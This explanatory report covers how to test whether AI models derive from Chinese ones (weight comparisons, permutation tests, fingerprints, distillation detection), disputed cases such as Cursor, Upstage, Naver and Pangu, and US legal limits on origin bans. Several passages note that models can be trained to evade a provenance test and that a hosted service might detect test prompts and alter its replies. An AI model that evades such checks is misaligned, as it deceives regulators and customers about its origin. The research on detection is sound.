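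The bill does not define "integrity reference", but the phrase probably means a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so comparing hashes would reveal an unaltered copy of Qwen that a supplier had renamed. Changing a single weight gives the file a completely different hash, so this check cannot reveal a fine-tuned copy.

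The dataset entries would be harder to complete. They cover the training text and any data the system consults while it runs. A contractor that fine-tunes an open-weight model could usually list only its own fine-tuning examples. Section 1652 also contains no procedure for checking the entries. A contractor that lies risks a fraud claim, but an honest one whose supplier concealed the base model would pass the error on.

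### Comparing weights

Developers normally start training a new model from random weights. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they are trained on the same text. A fine-tuned model starts from the finished weights of its base model, and its weights usually stay close to those of the base model.

To compare two models of the same design, a tester can list their weights in the same order and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

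cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of a million numbers centred on zero, it is typically within about 0.001 of zero. Real models are less random, and Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found an average of 0.034 between unrelated models. They also used models built from Meta's Llama 2 to measure how far the similarity falls as developers train a model further.

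| Model built from Llama 2 | Further training, in tokens | Cosine similarity to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.533 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 |

Llemma's score is about 15 times the average for unrelated models. But Tang and colleagues counted a pair as related only if it scored at least 0.5, and slightly more training could have put Llemma below that cutoff. Direct comparison fails after structured pruning, in which a developer removes whole parts of a model to make it smaller. The remaining weights no longer line up with the original's, and the similarity of pruned Llama 2 models was only 0.02 to 0.03.

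### The permutation test

A permutation test replaces the arbitrary cut-off with a probability. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, each with its own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping two of them along with their connections does not change the model's answers.

Suppose a tester compares models A and B by pairing each unit in A with the unit in the same position in B. If B was built from A, each unit in B developed from its counterpart in A, so the pairs should be similar. If the models come from separate training runs, units in the same position are no more alike than units in different positions.

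The tester then shuffles A's units, measures the similarity again and repeats this many times. For independent models, the original order should match B no better than the shuffled orders do. The p-value, the probability of so good a match arising by chance between independent models, is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

where T is the number of shuffles and k is how many of them match B at least as well as the original order. With 99 shuffles, the original order of an independent model has only a 1 in 100 chance of coming first.

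Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an impractical number of shuffles. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster test. It pairs every unit in A with a different unit in B so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. In a layer with four units, independent models would produce the original order one time in 24. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all the layers, so its p-values can be far smaller.

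Zhu and colleagues tried this test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷). The related models included Llemma, which the test identified even though its raw similarity had fallen to about 0.5. The test also correctly found no link between two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

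The p-values are exact only if the models have the same architecture and nobody has reordered the units after training. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first works out which units correspond. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of independently trained models were distributed as true p-values would be. The test could also match parts of models. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and keeping only some of its layers, and the test identified which ones.

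Other recent methods also work on heavily altered models. The method in *SELF* (2025) recognised pruned and merged relatives of Llama 2, as well as fine-tuned ones that older weight comparisons had missed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights leave a signature that later training did not erase. For one model design, every related pair had a p-value below 0.01.

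### Error rates with full access

Tang and colleagues compared several methods on seven model families, using 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Direct cosine comparison could not handle quantized models, so its figures come from 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.

| What the method compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
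| Combinations of weights that reordering does not affect | 93.9% | 0% |
| Internal activity on the same text (three methods) | 100% | 71 to 100% |
| How much each layer changes that activity | 100% | 0% |

The three methods that compare internal activity did so badly because models trained on similar text tend to represent it in similar ways. For example, after a statistical correction, one method rated a small Qwen3 model as closer to a separately trained Qwen2.5 model than to its own fine-tuned version. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false matches but also missed some related pairs, because their scores overlapped with those of unrelated pairs.

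Tang and colleagues developed the last method in the table themselves. It runs 200 short texts through each model and records how strongly each layer alters the model's internal numbers. It scored Code Llama and Llemma above 0.99 against Llama 2, and the pruned models at 0.88 or more. The researchers trained models to evade it, but the scores stayed above the cut-off as long as the owner kept the 200 texts secret.

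Other researchers need to confirm these results. Even with no false matches in 672 pairs, the true false-match rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent, and possibly higher because all the pairs come from the same seven families. The largest models in this comparison had 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as DeepSeek's V4.

A match also doesn't show which model came first, or whether either was built from the other. For example, the weights of DeepSeek's distilled Llama would match those of any American fine-tune of the same Llama, although neither model was built from the other. The tester would have to compare both with the original Llama to find that they were built from it. Release dates often help, but Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing a full family tree to future work.

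### Testing a model by its answers

Customers of a hosted service can see only the model's replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only those replies. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the first token of the suspect's reply matches that of each other model. The suspect counts as derived from the possible parent only if it matches that model significantly more often than it matches any control model.

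On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models using 3,000 prompts each. Of the parent models it identified, 90 to 95 percent were correct. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

In the larger and more varied collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56 to 77 percent, but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95 to 92 percent. With more prompts, the test can detect weaker similarities, some of which have nothing to do with lineage. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from that collection, fewer than 10 percent of the matches were correct. If all the controls are general chatbots, for example, two coding models will look unusually similar to each other.

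Training on similar data can also make separately trained models look related. Wu, Zhao and Chen gave 32 models 250 unfinished sentences and compared the 20 most likely next tokens. This needs more access than most hosted services give, though it still compares the models' outputs, not their weights. The overlap averaged 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.22 for models with no known relationship. Correcting for shared vocabulary reduced the first two figures to 0.35 and 0.33, so the separately trained models still looked at least as closely related as a fine-tuned model and its base. Each of these two averages comes from only three pairs, but models that other organisations had trained on the same data showed the same pattern.

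Shared training data is a serious problem for a rule about national origin. An American and a Chinese laboratory can train on the same public collection of web pages, and their models may then resemble each other without either having copied anything.

For models that do share weights, the method may still be good enough to identify the country. Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base models of five DeepSeek distilled models. The true base ranked first once and second four times, behind a close relative such as another version of the same Qwen model. A regulator who picked the top result would have named the wrong base model in four of the five cases, but the right company in all five.

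Heavy retraining weakens tests based on answers much more than tests based on weights. When Zhu and colleagues compared the models' predictions, Code Llama differed more from Llama 2, its base, than two independently trained models did. Testing the weights still showed beyond reasonable doubt that the two were related.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to avoid false matches between models trained on similar data. Developers usually shuffle their training text, and models tend to retain text from late in training slightly better. The original developer can check whether a suspect model assigns higher probabilities to passages from late in the original training run than to earlier ones. A model that someone else trained on the same passages in a different order should not show this pattern.

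The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The test requires the original training data in its original order, which few developers publish. DeepSeek could use the test to prove that an American company had built a product on DeepSeek's model, but an American agency couldn't run it unless DeepSeek provided that data.

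Most tests based on answers also assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Nikolić and colleagues mainly evaluated their test on developers who did not know about it. *Stemma* (2026) likewise assumes that the suspect service does not detect the test questions or alter its replies to them. That assumption is reasonable when a supplier forgot to declare a base model, but less so when the supplier stands to lose a defence contract.

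### Marks planted by the developer

A developer can make its models easier to recognise by planting a mark before release, such as an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it was probably built from the marked one.

A single odd answer could be a coincidence, so developers plant many. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most unmarked models had much less than a 10 percent chance of giving any particular planted answer. Even with a 10 percent chance, an unmarked model would give at least five of ten planted answers only about once in 600 tests, if its answers were independent.

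Answers planted in a model as marks don't always survive when the model is altered. The method in *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) planted between 93 and 99.5 percent of its marks successfully, but keeping them detectable after merging and heavy pruning is still an unsolved problem. In *EverTracer* (2025), fewer than 30 percent of the marks worked after three kinds of moderate pruning. *EverTracer* still describes the signal as strong and reliable, because a statistical score separated marked from unmarked models with an AUC above 0.74. An AUC of 0.74 means a randomly chosen marked model outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one 74 percent of the time. That is useful supporting evidence, but far too weak to disqualify a supplier.

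Marks are better suited to enforcing a law against distillation than a ban on Chinese derivatives, because they help the developer that plants them. American companies can mark their own models to catch foreign firms that distil them. To enforce the ban with marks, Washington would need Chinese companies to mark their models and reveal the secret questions, and nobody can add a mark to the copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded.

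### Why distillation is harder to prove

Comparing weights can't link a student to its teacher, however much the student learned, because the student's weights come from its own base model or random start. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student and its teacher as independent. Their test would trace DeepSeek's distilled Llama to Meta. The hypothetical Ohio start-up's model, trained from scratch on DeepSeek V4's answers, would pass every weight test, although section 1651 would ban it.

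The remaining evidence is in what the student writes or considers likely. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collected answers from several possible teachers. They then calculated how probable each answer was according to the student, compared with an earlier version of the same model:

score = average log-probability per token under the student − the same average under the earlier version

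The true teacher's answers should have the highest score, because training on them made similar text more probable. The test needs the earlier version because some text is easy for any model to predict. The probabilities alone never identified two of the three teachers in the experiment. When the test used the earlier version, it identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had trained. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly released models known to have learned from R1.

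All of those tests relied on the real teacher being on the list. A regulator first has to find out whether any listed model was the teacher. The test answered this correctly 82.9 percent of the time for new students of teachers it had been calibrated on, but only 60.5 percent of the time for new teachers. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list in this harder version, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

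The test also depends on access to the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they never correctly identified it as the teacher. This makes Chinese open-weight teachers easier to detect than American models that hide their reasoning, because anyone can run the open weights and collect the full reasoning. The tester also needs a suitable earlier version of the student. An American company may never have published one, but a government customer could ask for it.

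Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead train some new models on the teacher's reasoning and others without it, then check which group the suspect resembles. The test detected every distilled model with the false-alarm rate set at 2 percent, but this preliminary study used one teacher and one type of student.

Text watermarks can survive distillation too. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's word choices, and a student model trained on the text can learn it. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on watermarked reasoning showed the pattern far more clearly than chance could explain. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the pattern also passed to a student with a different architecture. Students trained on unmarked text set off the detector in that study slightly more often than the intended 1 percent, so its false-alarm rate needs checking on students as well as on ordinary models.

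### Text from other models on the web

The AI-written text that laboratories collect from the web could also produce false matches. Rawat and colleagues could identify a small student model's teacher after the student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers. Their students trained on little else, and 32 answers scattered through trillions of tokens would probably leave no measurable trace. But if a laboratory collects millions of web pages that people wrote with DeepSeek, the laboratory's model could look like DeepSeek's student.

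Another of their experiments may illustrate the problem. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use certain unusual characters more often than other models do, and the researchers checked other models for the same pattern. All four models they had trained on o1's answers showed it. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models also showed it, more weakly, although the researchers did not expect them to be distilled from o1. The Gemma models may have learned the pattern from web text, but the experiment can't confirm this.

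A positive result shows that a model probably learned from text like the suspected teacher's. It doesn't show who collected that text or whether they did so deliberately. The suspected teacher and the student may both have learned from a third model.

A strong signal also does not mean that the teacher supplied much of the training text, which matters for the phrase "material part" in section 1651. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a mark appeared only in a teacher's answers to mathematics problems. When those answers made up 5 percent of the student's 1,000 training examples, the student reproduced the mark in 57 of 100 test answers. Raising their share sixteenfold, to 80 percent, increased that number only to 93.

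### Screening a thousand models

Even an accurate test produces many false accusations when derived models are rare. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 models for descent from a banned one, using a test that detects 90 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

| | If 50 models are derived | If 5 models are derived |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models flagged, on average | 45 | 4.5 |
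| Other models flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Share of flagged models that are derived | 83% | 31% |

If *b* is the proportion of derived models, the share of hits that are correct is 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.01(1 − b)). The test is the same in both columns, but more than two-thirds of the accused suppliers in the second column are innocent.

For the same reason, the rate of correct matches that Nikolić and colleagues report, 90 to 95 percent, would not hold for a typical group of suppliers. Of the 531 models in their larger collection, 383 were derived from another model. In a group with few derived models, a much smaller share of the matches would be correct.

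The agency could run a second test on the flagged models. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 98 percent of the models flagged by both would be derived from the banned one, even if only five of the original thousand were. But two tests based on models' answers would probably make the same errors, because a model that resembles the banned one through shared training data will resemble it in both tests.

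A comparison of weights is a much better second test, because shared data does not affect it. If the agency required a p-value below one in a million, it could check all 1,000 models with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of any false match, as long as the test's assumptions held. The contract could require suppliers of flagged models to give an independent laboratory access to the weights. A suspected student would have no shared weights for the laboratory to find, so the agency would have to ask for the developer's training records.

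## What happened when a model's origin was disputed?

Statistical tests have raised suspicions about a model's origin more often than they have settled them. The American firm Cursor admitted using a Chinese base model after a user found the model's name in network traffic. In South Korea, Upstage answered a similar accusation by opening its training records. Naver, also in South Korea, lost its place in a state competition over a component it had openly taken from Alibaba. The dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu came from Alibaba's Qwen was never clearly resolved.

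### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own coding model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credits the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run" but doesn't mention that Moonshot did the earlier pre-training.

A developer named Fynn found this out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what passes between an app and a server. The requested model's name included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which evidently means Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly did the same for Composer 2.

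Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the base model within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a mistake not to mention it. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat still raises the possibility that Cursor had not met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

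The admission established that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but not how much of the model was Cursor's own work. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's training. On that figure, Cursor used three times as much computing as Moonshot, which is nine times the European Union's threshold for a new model. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would still treat the model as a derivative.

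Scores in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which does name Kimi, give a mixed picture of what the extra training achieved.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi did when Cursor measured it, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot published for Kimi. Much of Composer 2's skill at software repair may therefore have come from the base model.

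Cursor was more open about the next version, naming Kimi K2.5 as the base in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. handyai (2026), in the newsletter *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the total computing at 85 percent. By share of computing, Composer 2.5 is thus more American than Composer 2, but it is still built on a Chinese model, as Composer 2 was. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which would have no Chinese base. Meanwhile, Cursor's use of Kimi drew a congressional inquiry.

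Fynn discovered the model's origin only because Cursor had carelessly left a revealing model ID in place. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. If Cursor had done so, its customers could have examined only the model's answers for evidence of its origin.

### Upstage and the LayerNorm figure

South Korea's science ministry has had to judge models against a rule of origin. Its programme for independent foundation models, known as Dokpamo, lends computing power to competing teams and eliminates some of them at each stage. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the ministry requires a domestic model whose developer carried out everything from design to pre-training, so a fine-tuned foreign model does not qualify.

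Five teams presented their models in December 2025. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the AI company Sionic AI, alleged that one of the models, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko based the claim on a 96.8 percent similarity between certain LayerNorm parameters of the two models.

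LayerNorm parameters are a small set of weights that rescale the numbers passing through each layer. Developers usually start them all at 1, and most stay positive during training. Cosine similarity is a poor test for such numbers, because two lists of positive values point in roughly the same direction even if they have nothing to do with each other. If the values in both lists have mean μ and standard deviation σ and vary independently, the expected similarity is about

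μ² / (μ² + σ²)

When σ is 18 percent of μ, this comes to 0.968, the figure Ko reported. Two unrelated models could therefore easily have produced Ko's result. LayerNorm parameters also account for fewer than one in 100,000 parameters in a model this size, so even a genuine match would have left nearly all of Solar Open's weights unexamined.

Upstage responded the next day with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, which about 2,000 others watched online. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The checkpoints are strong evidence because a model trained from scratch predicts text very poorly at first, while a fine-tuned copy of GLM would have predicted it well from the first step. A company could forge such a history only by producing a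 long series of working models that fit the log.

Ko apologised within days, and Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* describes the matter as resolved. People accepted the training records as evidence that the model was original. It had looked unoriginal because the LayerNorm test was weak.

### Naver's borrowed encoder

The allegation against Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, was harder to rebut. Its entry, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, used a vision encoder from Qwen, a component that converts images into numbers the language model can process. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. If that figure covers the encoder's weights generally, separate training cannot plausibly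 explain it. The comparison was hardly needed, because Naver acknowledged using the component.

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. Ten outside specialists had read every team's technical report and training logs. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) sets out the standards they applied:

- On the technical side, the team had to train the model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and learning process, though it could use open-source tools.
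- As a matter of policy, no outside licence could limit the country's control of the model.
- The ethical standard was transparency and compliance with open-source licences.

Naver passed the performance tests but failed the technical standard. A second team, NC AI, was eliminated because of its benchmark results. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a translated transcript of the ministry's briefing, records that Naver's technical report disclosed that its video and audio encoders used an open model's weights "as-is". After the controversy began, Naver said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was only a small part of the system. Officials replied that the evaluation had already ended, so they never ruled on whether a small enough foreign part might be acceptable. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply.

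At the same briefing, the ministry cleared Upstage and SK Telecom of technical violations. Reviewers had criticised how both companies credited earlier work, but most considered this an ethical shortcoming that should not decide whether a team passed.

The ministry thus let teams borrow part of a model's design but not its trained weights. A reviewer with the training logs can apply that rule more easily than section 1651's "material part" wording. But officials explained the rule in two ways. According to the transcript, the problem was that Naver had never updated the borrowed weights, which suggests that some further training might have been enough for the entry to pass. The Korea Times quotes Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung as saying that a team using an open model had to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them from its own data. A fine-tuned Qwen encoder could pass under the first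 explanation but would fail under the second.

Some Korean experts thought the ministry had chosen the wrong test. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the test should be whether a developer has the legal right to modify and run a model independently. Naver might well have passed that test, because Qwen's licence allowed free use. Industry experts countered that Alibaba could change its terms later, according to The Asia Business Daily. That risk is more serious for future versions than for a file Naver already has. Neither argument depends on whether the encoder would bring Chinese political content with it, the usual concern in American debates.

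### What the ministry did next

After January, the ministry planned to vary each team's score according to how much of the training it had done itself. In the second round, in August 2026, outside experts still checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

Motif Technologies, the team that lost, had gone especially far in building its own technology, including its architecture and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), Motif had the best result of the four on an international index of model performance but apparently did poorly on usability. It scored 47 points on the index, about three-quarters of the leading American model's 63, while the programme's target was 95 percent.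 The ministry could verify the models' independence, but that independence did not make them competitive. By October the government was planning a separate programme for more powerful models, to begin in March 2027.

Upstage initialised its second-round model from Solar Open 1, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The January wording did not settle whether this is allowed. Read literally, a requirement for newly initialised weights would exclude the new model, though a ministry worried about foreign dependence has no reason to object when a company builds on its own work. The January check now matters for both models, because if Solar Open 1 had come from GLM, Solar Open 2 would have too.

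Naver also returned to government work. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in September a consortium led by Naver beat one led by SK Telecom for a project to build a sovereign cybersecurity model. Unlike the American bans on DeepSeek, the ministry's earlier rejection of Naver's model did not blacklist the company.

### Huawei's Pangu

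Both companies in the Pangu dispute were Chinese, so its outcome would not change the model's country of origin. The dispute still illustrates how hard it is to use statistics alone to settle whether one model was derived from another.

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, or expanding the smaller model into a larger one and training it further. For every layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in the attention matrices, which relate words to one another. This gave each model a curve from its first layer to its last. The correlation between Pangu's curve and Qwen's was 0.927, where 1 would mean exactly the same shape.

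A standard deviation measures only how spread out the weights are. Two layers can have the same spread even if they have no weights in common, and separately trained models of similar design may develop similar curves. A reply on GitHub, which Chinese press reports attributed to the Pangu team, applied the same method to an older Baichuan model and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 with Pangu and two Qwen models. If Baichuan's model is unrelated to them, HonestAGI's 0.927 is high but not extraordinary. HonestAGI would have needed to test many more unrelated pairs to estimate how often chance or shared design produces a correlation that high.

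Critics also noticed an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's published code. This was good evidence that Huawei had reused Alibaba's software, which the licence permitted, but a developer can run borrowed code on weights it trained itself. On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences for open-source code. An anonymous writer who claimed to be on the Pangu team then accused colleagues of presenting retrained Qwen models as their own. Outsiders could not check the writer's identity or most of the details.

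Unlike Upstage later, Huawei did not respond with a public inspection of its logs and checkpoints, so both the accusation and the denial rest largely on trust. Both sets of weights are public, so a neutral laboratory could compare them individually, which would be much stronger evidence than comparing their spread.

### Outputs that cross borders

Disputes over distillation need evidence other than a comparison of weights. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but did not publish it. Users had already noticed that DeepSeek's V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. This was weak evidence of distillation, because V3 could have picked up the name from the many web pages that quote a chatbot calling itself ChatGPT.

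DeepSeek gave its most detailed reply in September 2025, in material accompanying its Nature article on R1. The company denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based this on internet addresses, account details and information from other companies. Some of the requests attributed to DeepSeek asked for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the answers to train its own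 models to avoid censored subjects, which would mean that an American model had contributed to Chinese censorship.

Records like these are evidence that someone collected a provider's answers, but they do not show which finished model learned from them, or how much. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic attributed less than a fifth of that number of exchanges to DeepSeek, but sixteen times that number to MiniMax. Only the Chinese companies' training records could show how much of this material they used. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting these competitors, and outsiders have not seen its full logs.

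American companies have also trained on Chinese models' outputs, sometimes openly. Nvidia disclosed that it built its 2025 model Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and trained it partly on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. Nvidia's documentation for the accompanying public dataset credits Qwen and DeepSeek models with most of the more than 30 million examples it covers. The model's developer and base are both American, but it would be hard to argue under section 1651 that the Chinese contribution was immaterial. And if R1 did learn from OpenAI's answers, some of what Nvidia took from DeepSeek originally came from an American company.

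Developers can try to keep text generated by language models out of their training data. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens without using any such text, and that it tried to remove it from the sources it collected. The claim covers only pre-training, and a customer would need access to Microsoft's data to confirm it.

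## Are restrictions by origin lawful?

The US government can lawfully refuse to buy or run models from a particular country, and it can require contractors to do the same on government work. A ban on private use would be much harder to defend, especially for weights that Americans download and run themselves. No court has decided such a case, and the closest precedents concern foreign mail, encryption software and TikTok.

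### Government purchases and contracts

An agency that chooses software acts as a customer. The Atlantic Council notes that the government has "ample latitude" to avoid particular AI products without restricting private companies. The government also controls its own computers, so it can exclude software that is free to download.

Section 1532 names DeepSeek, so the company could argue that the law is a bill of attainder, meaning one that punishes a particular party without a trial. The Constitution prohibits such laws. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky made this argument after Congress banned its products from federal systems. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected it because Congress had acted to protect government networks, not to punish Kaspersky. DeepSeek would probably lose for the same reason.

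Purchasing decisions can still violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* reports that a federal judge found the Trump administration violated the amendment when it blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. An American company might bring a similar claim if officials excluded it for publicly defending Chinese models.

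The government has somewhat less freedom with contractors, because a contract condition can affect what a company does for other customers. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that a rule requiring groups that received federal AIDS money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution was unconstitutional, because it controlled what they said outside the funded programme. Section 1532 avoids this problem by covering only work on defence contracts.

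Congress has gone further with telecommunications equipment. Since 2020, it has barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even if the companies use it only for other customers. A federal judge in Texas upheld that law against Huawei's challenge. A similar rule for AI would be riskier, because a contractor could argue that a model, unlike a router, is a source of speech.

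### The right to receive foreign propaganda

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from certain foreign countries if officials considered it "communist political propaganda". The Post Office would send the addressee a card and destroy the item unless the addressee requested delivery within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*.

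The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). It held that the government could not make people ask in writing for their mail, because many, especially teachers and people with security clearances, would be afraid to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners’ Rights in the Time of Propaganda* describes this as the first decision to establish that listeners have First Amendment rights independent of the speaker's.

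Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Chinese developer Moonshot could not claim a right to send Kimi to Americans. An American could still claim a right to receive it. A rule that made people register with the government before downloading a Chinese model would closely resemble the reply-card requirement in *Lamont*.

In a separate opinion, Justice Brennan also rejected the argument that the United States could restrict propaganda from governments that block American publications. The same reasoning would count against a ban on Chinese models that Congress justified on the grounds that China keeps out American ones.

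However, nobody can read a file of weights the way Lamont could read the *Peking Review*. Users want the weights because a computer can use them to produce answers, so users would first have to persuade a court that the First Amendment covers the file as well as the answers.

### Bernstein and source code

The best-known case on whether software is speech began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classified it as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export it. Later rules treated posting the program on the internet as an export, so they also restricted what he could publish for other Americans.

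In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the export licensing system for encryption code was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could publish. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications that went to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The dissenting judge replied that most people want encryption code for what it does, and that exporting it is more like supplying a tool than speaking.

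The majority stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. Its opinion also has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Those judges never issued a ruling. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the government settled and let Bernstein post his code.

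Two other appeals courts later held that the First Amendment covers source code. But in 2001, one of them upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that weights generally are not speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are instructions for a machine, and even a skilled engineer cannot look at them and tell what they mean. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: a padlock is not speech, even though handing one to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

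Salib, in the Washington University Law Review, extends the doubt to a model's answers, arguing that they are not communications from any protected speaker because a chatbot can produce opinions that neither its developer nor its user has held. He still accepts weaker protection for tools that help people listen or speak, such as loudspeakers.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, takes the other side. He relies partly on the right to receive information regardless of its source. He also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails, much as social media companies do when they decide which posts to show. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" because they model expressive activity.

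The editorial argument is weak for an unaltered Chinese model, because Moonshot makes its choices in China, where it has no First Amendment rights. It is much stronger for an American derivative such as R1 1776, because Perplexity decided what the model should say about censored subjects and gave it a patriotic name. Rozenshtein accepts that releasing weights can sometimes express a message, such as opposition to a government policy. Even then, he says, the government could restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to the message.

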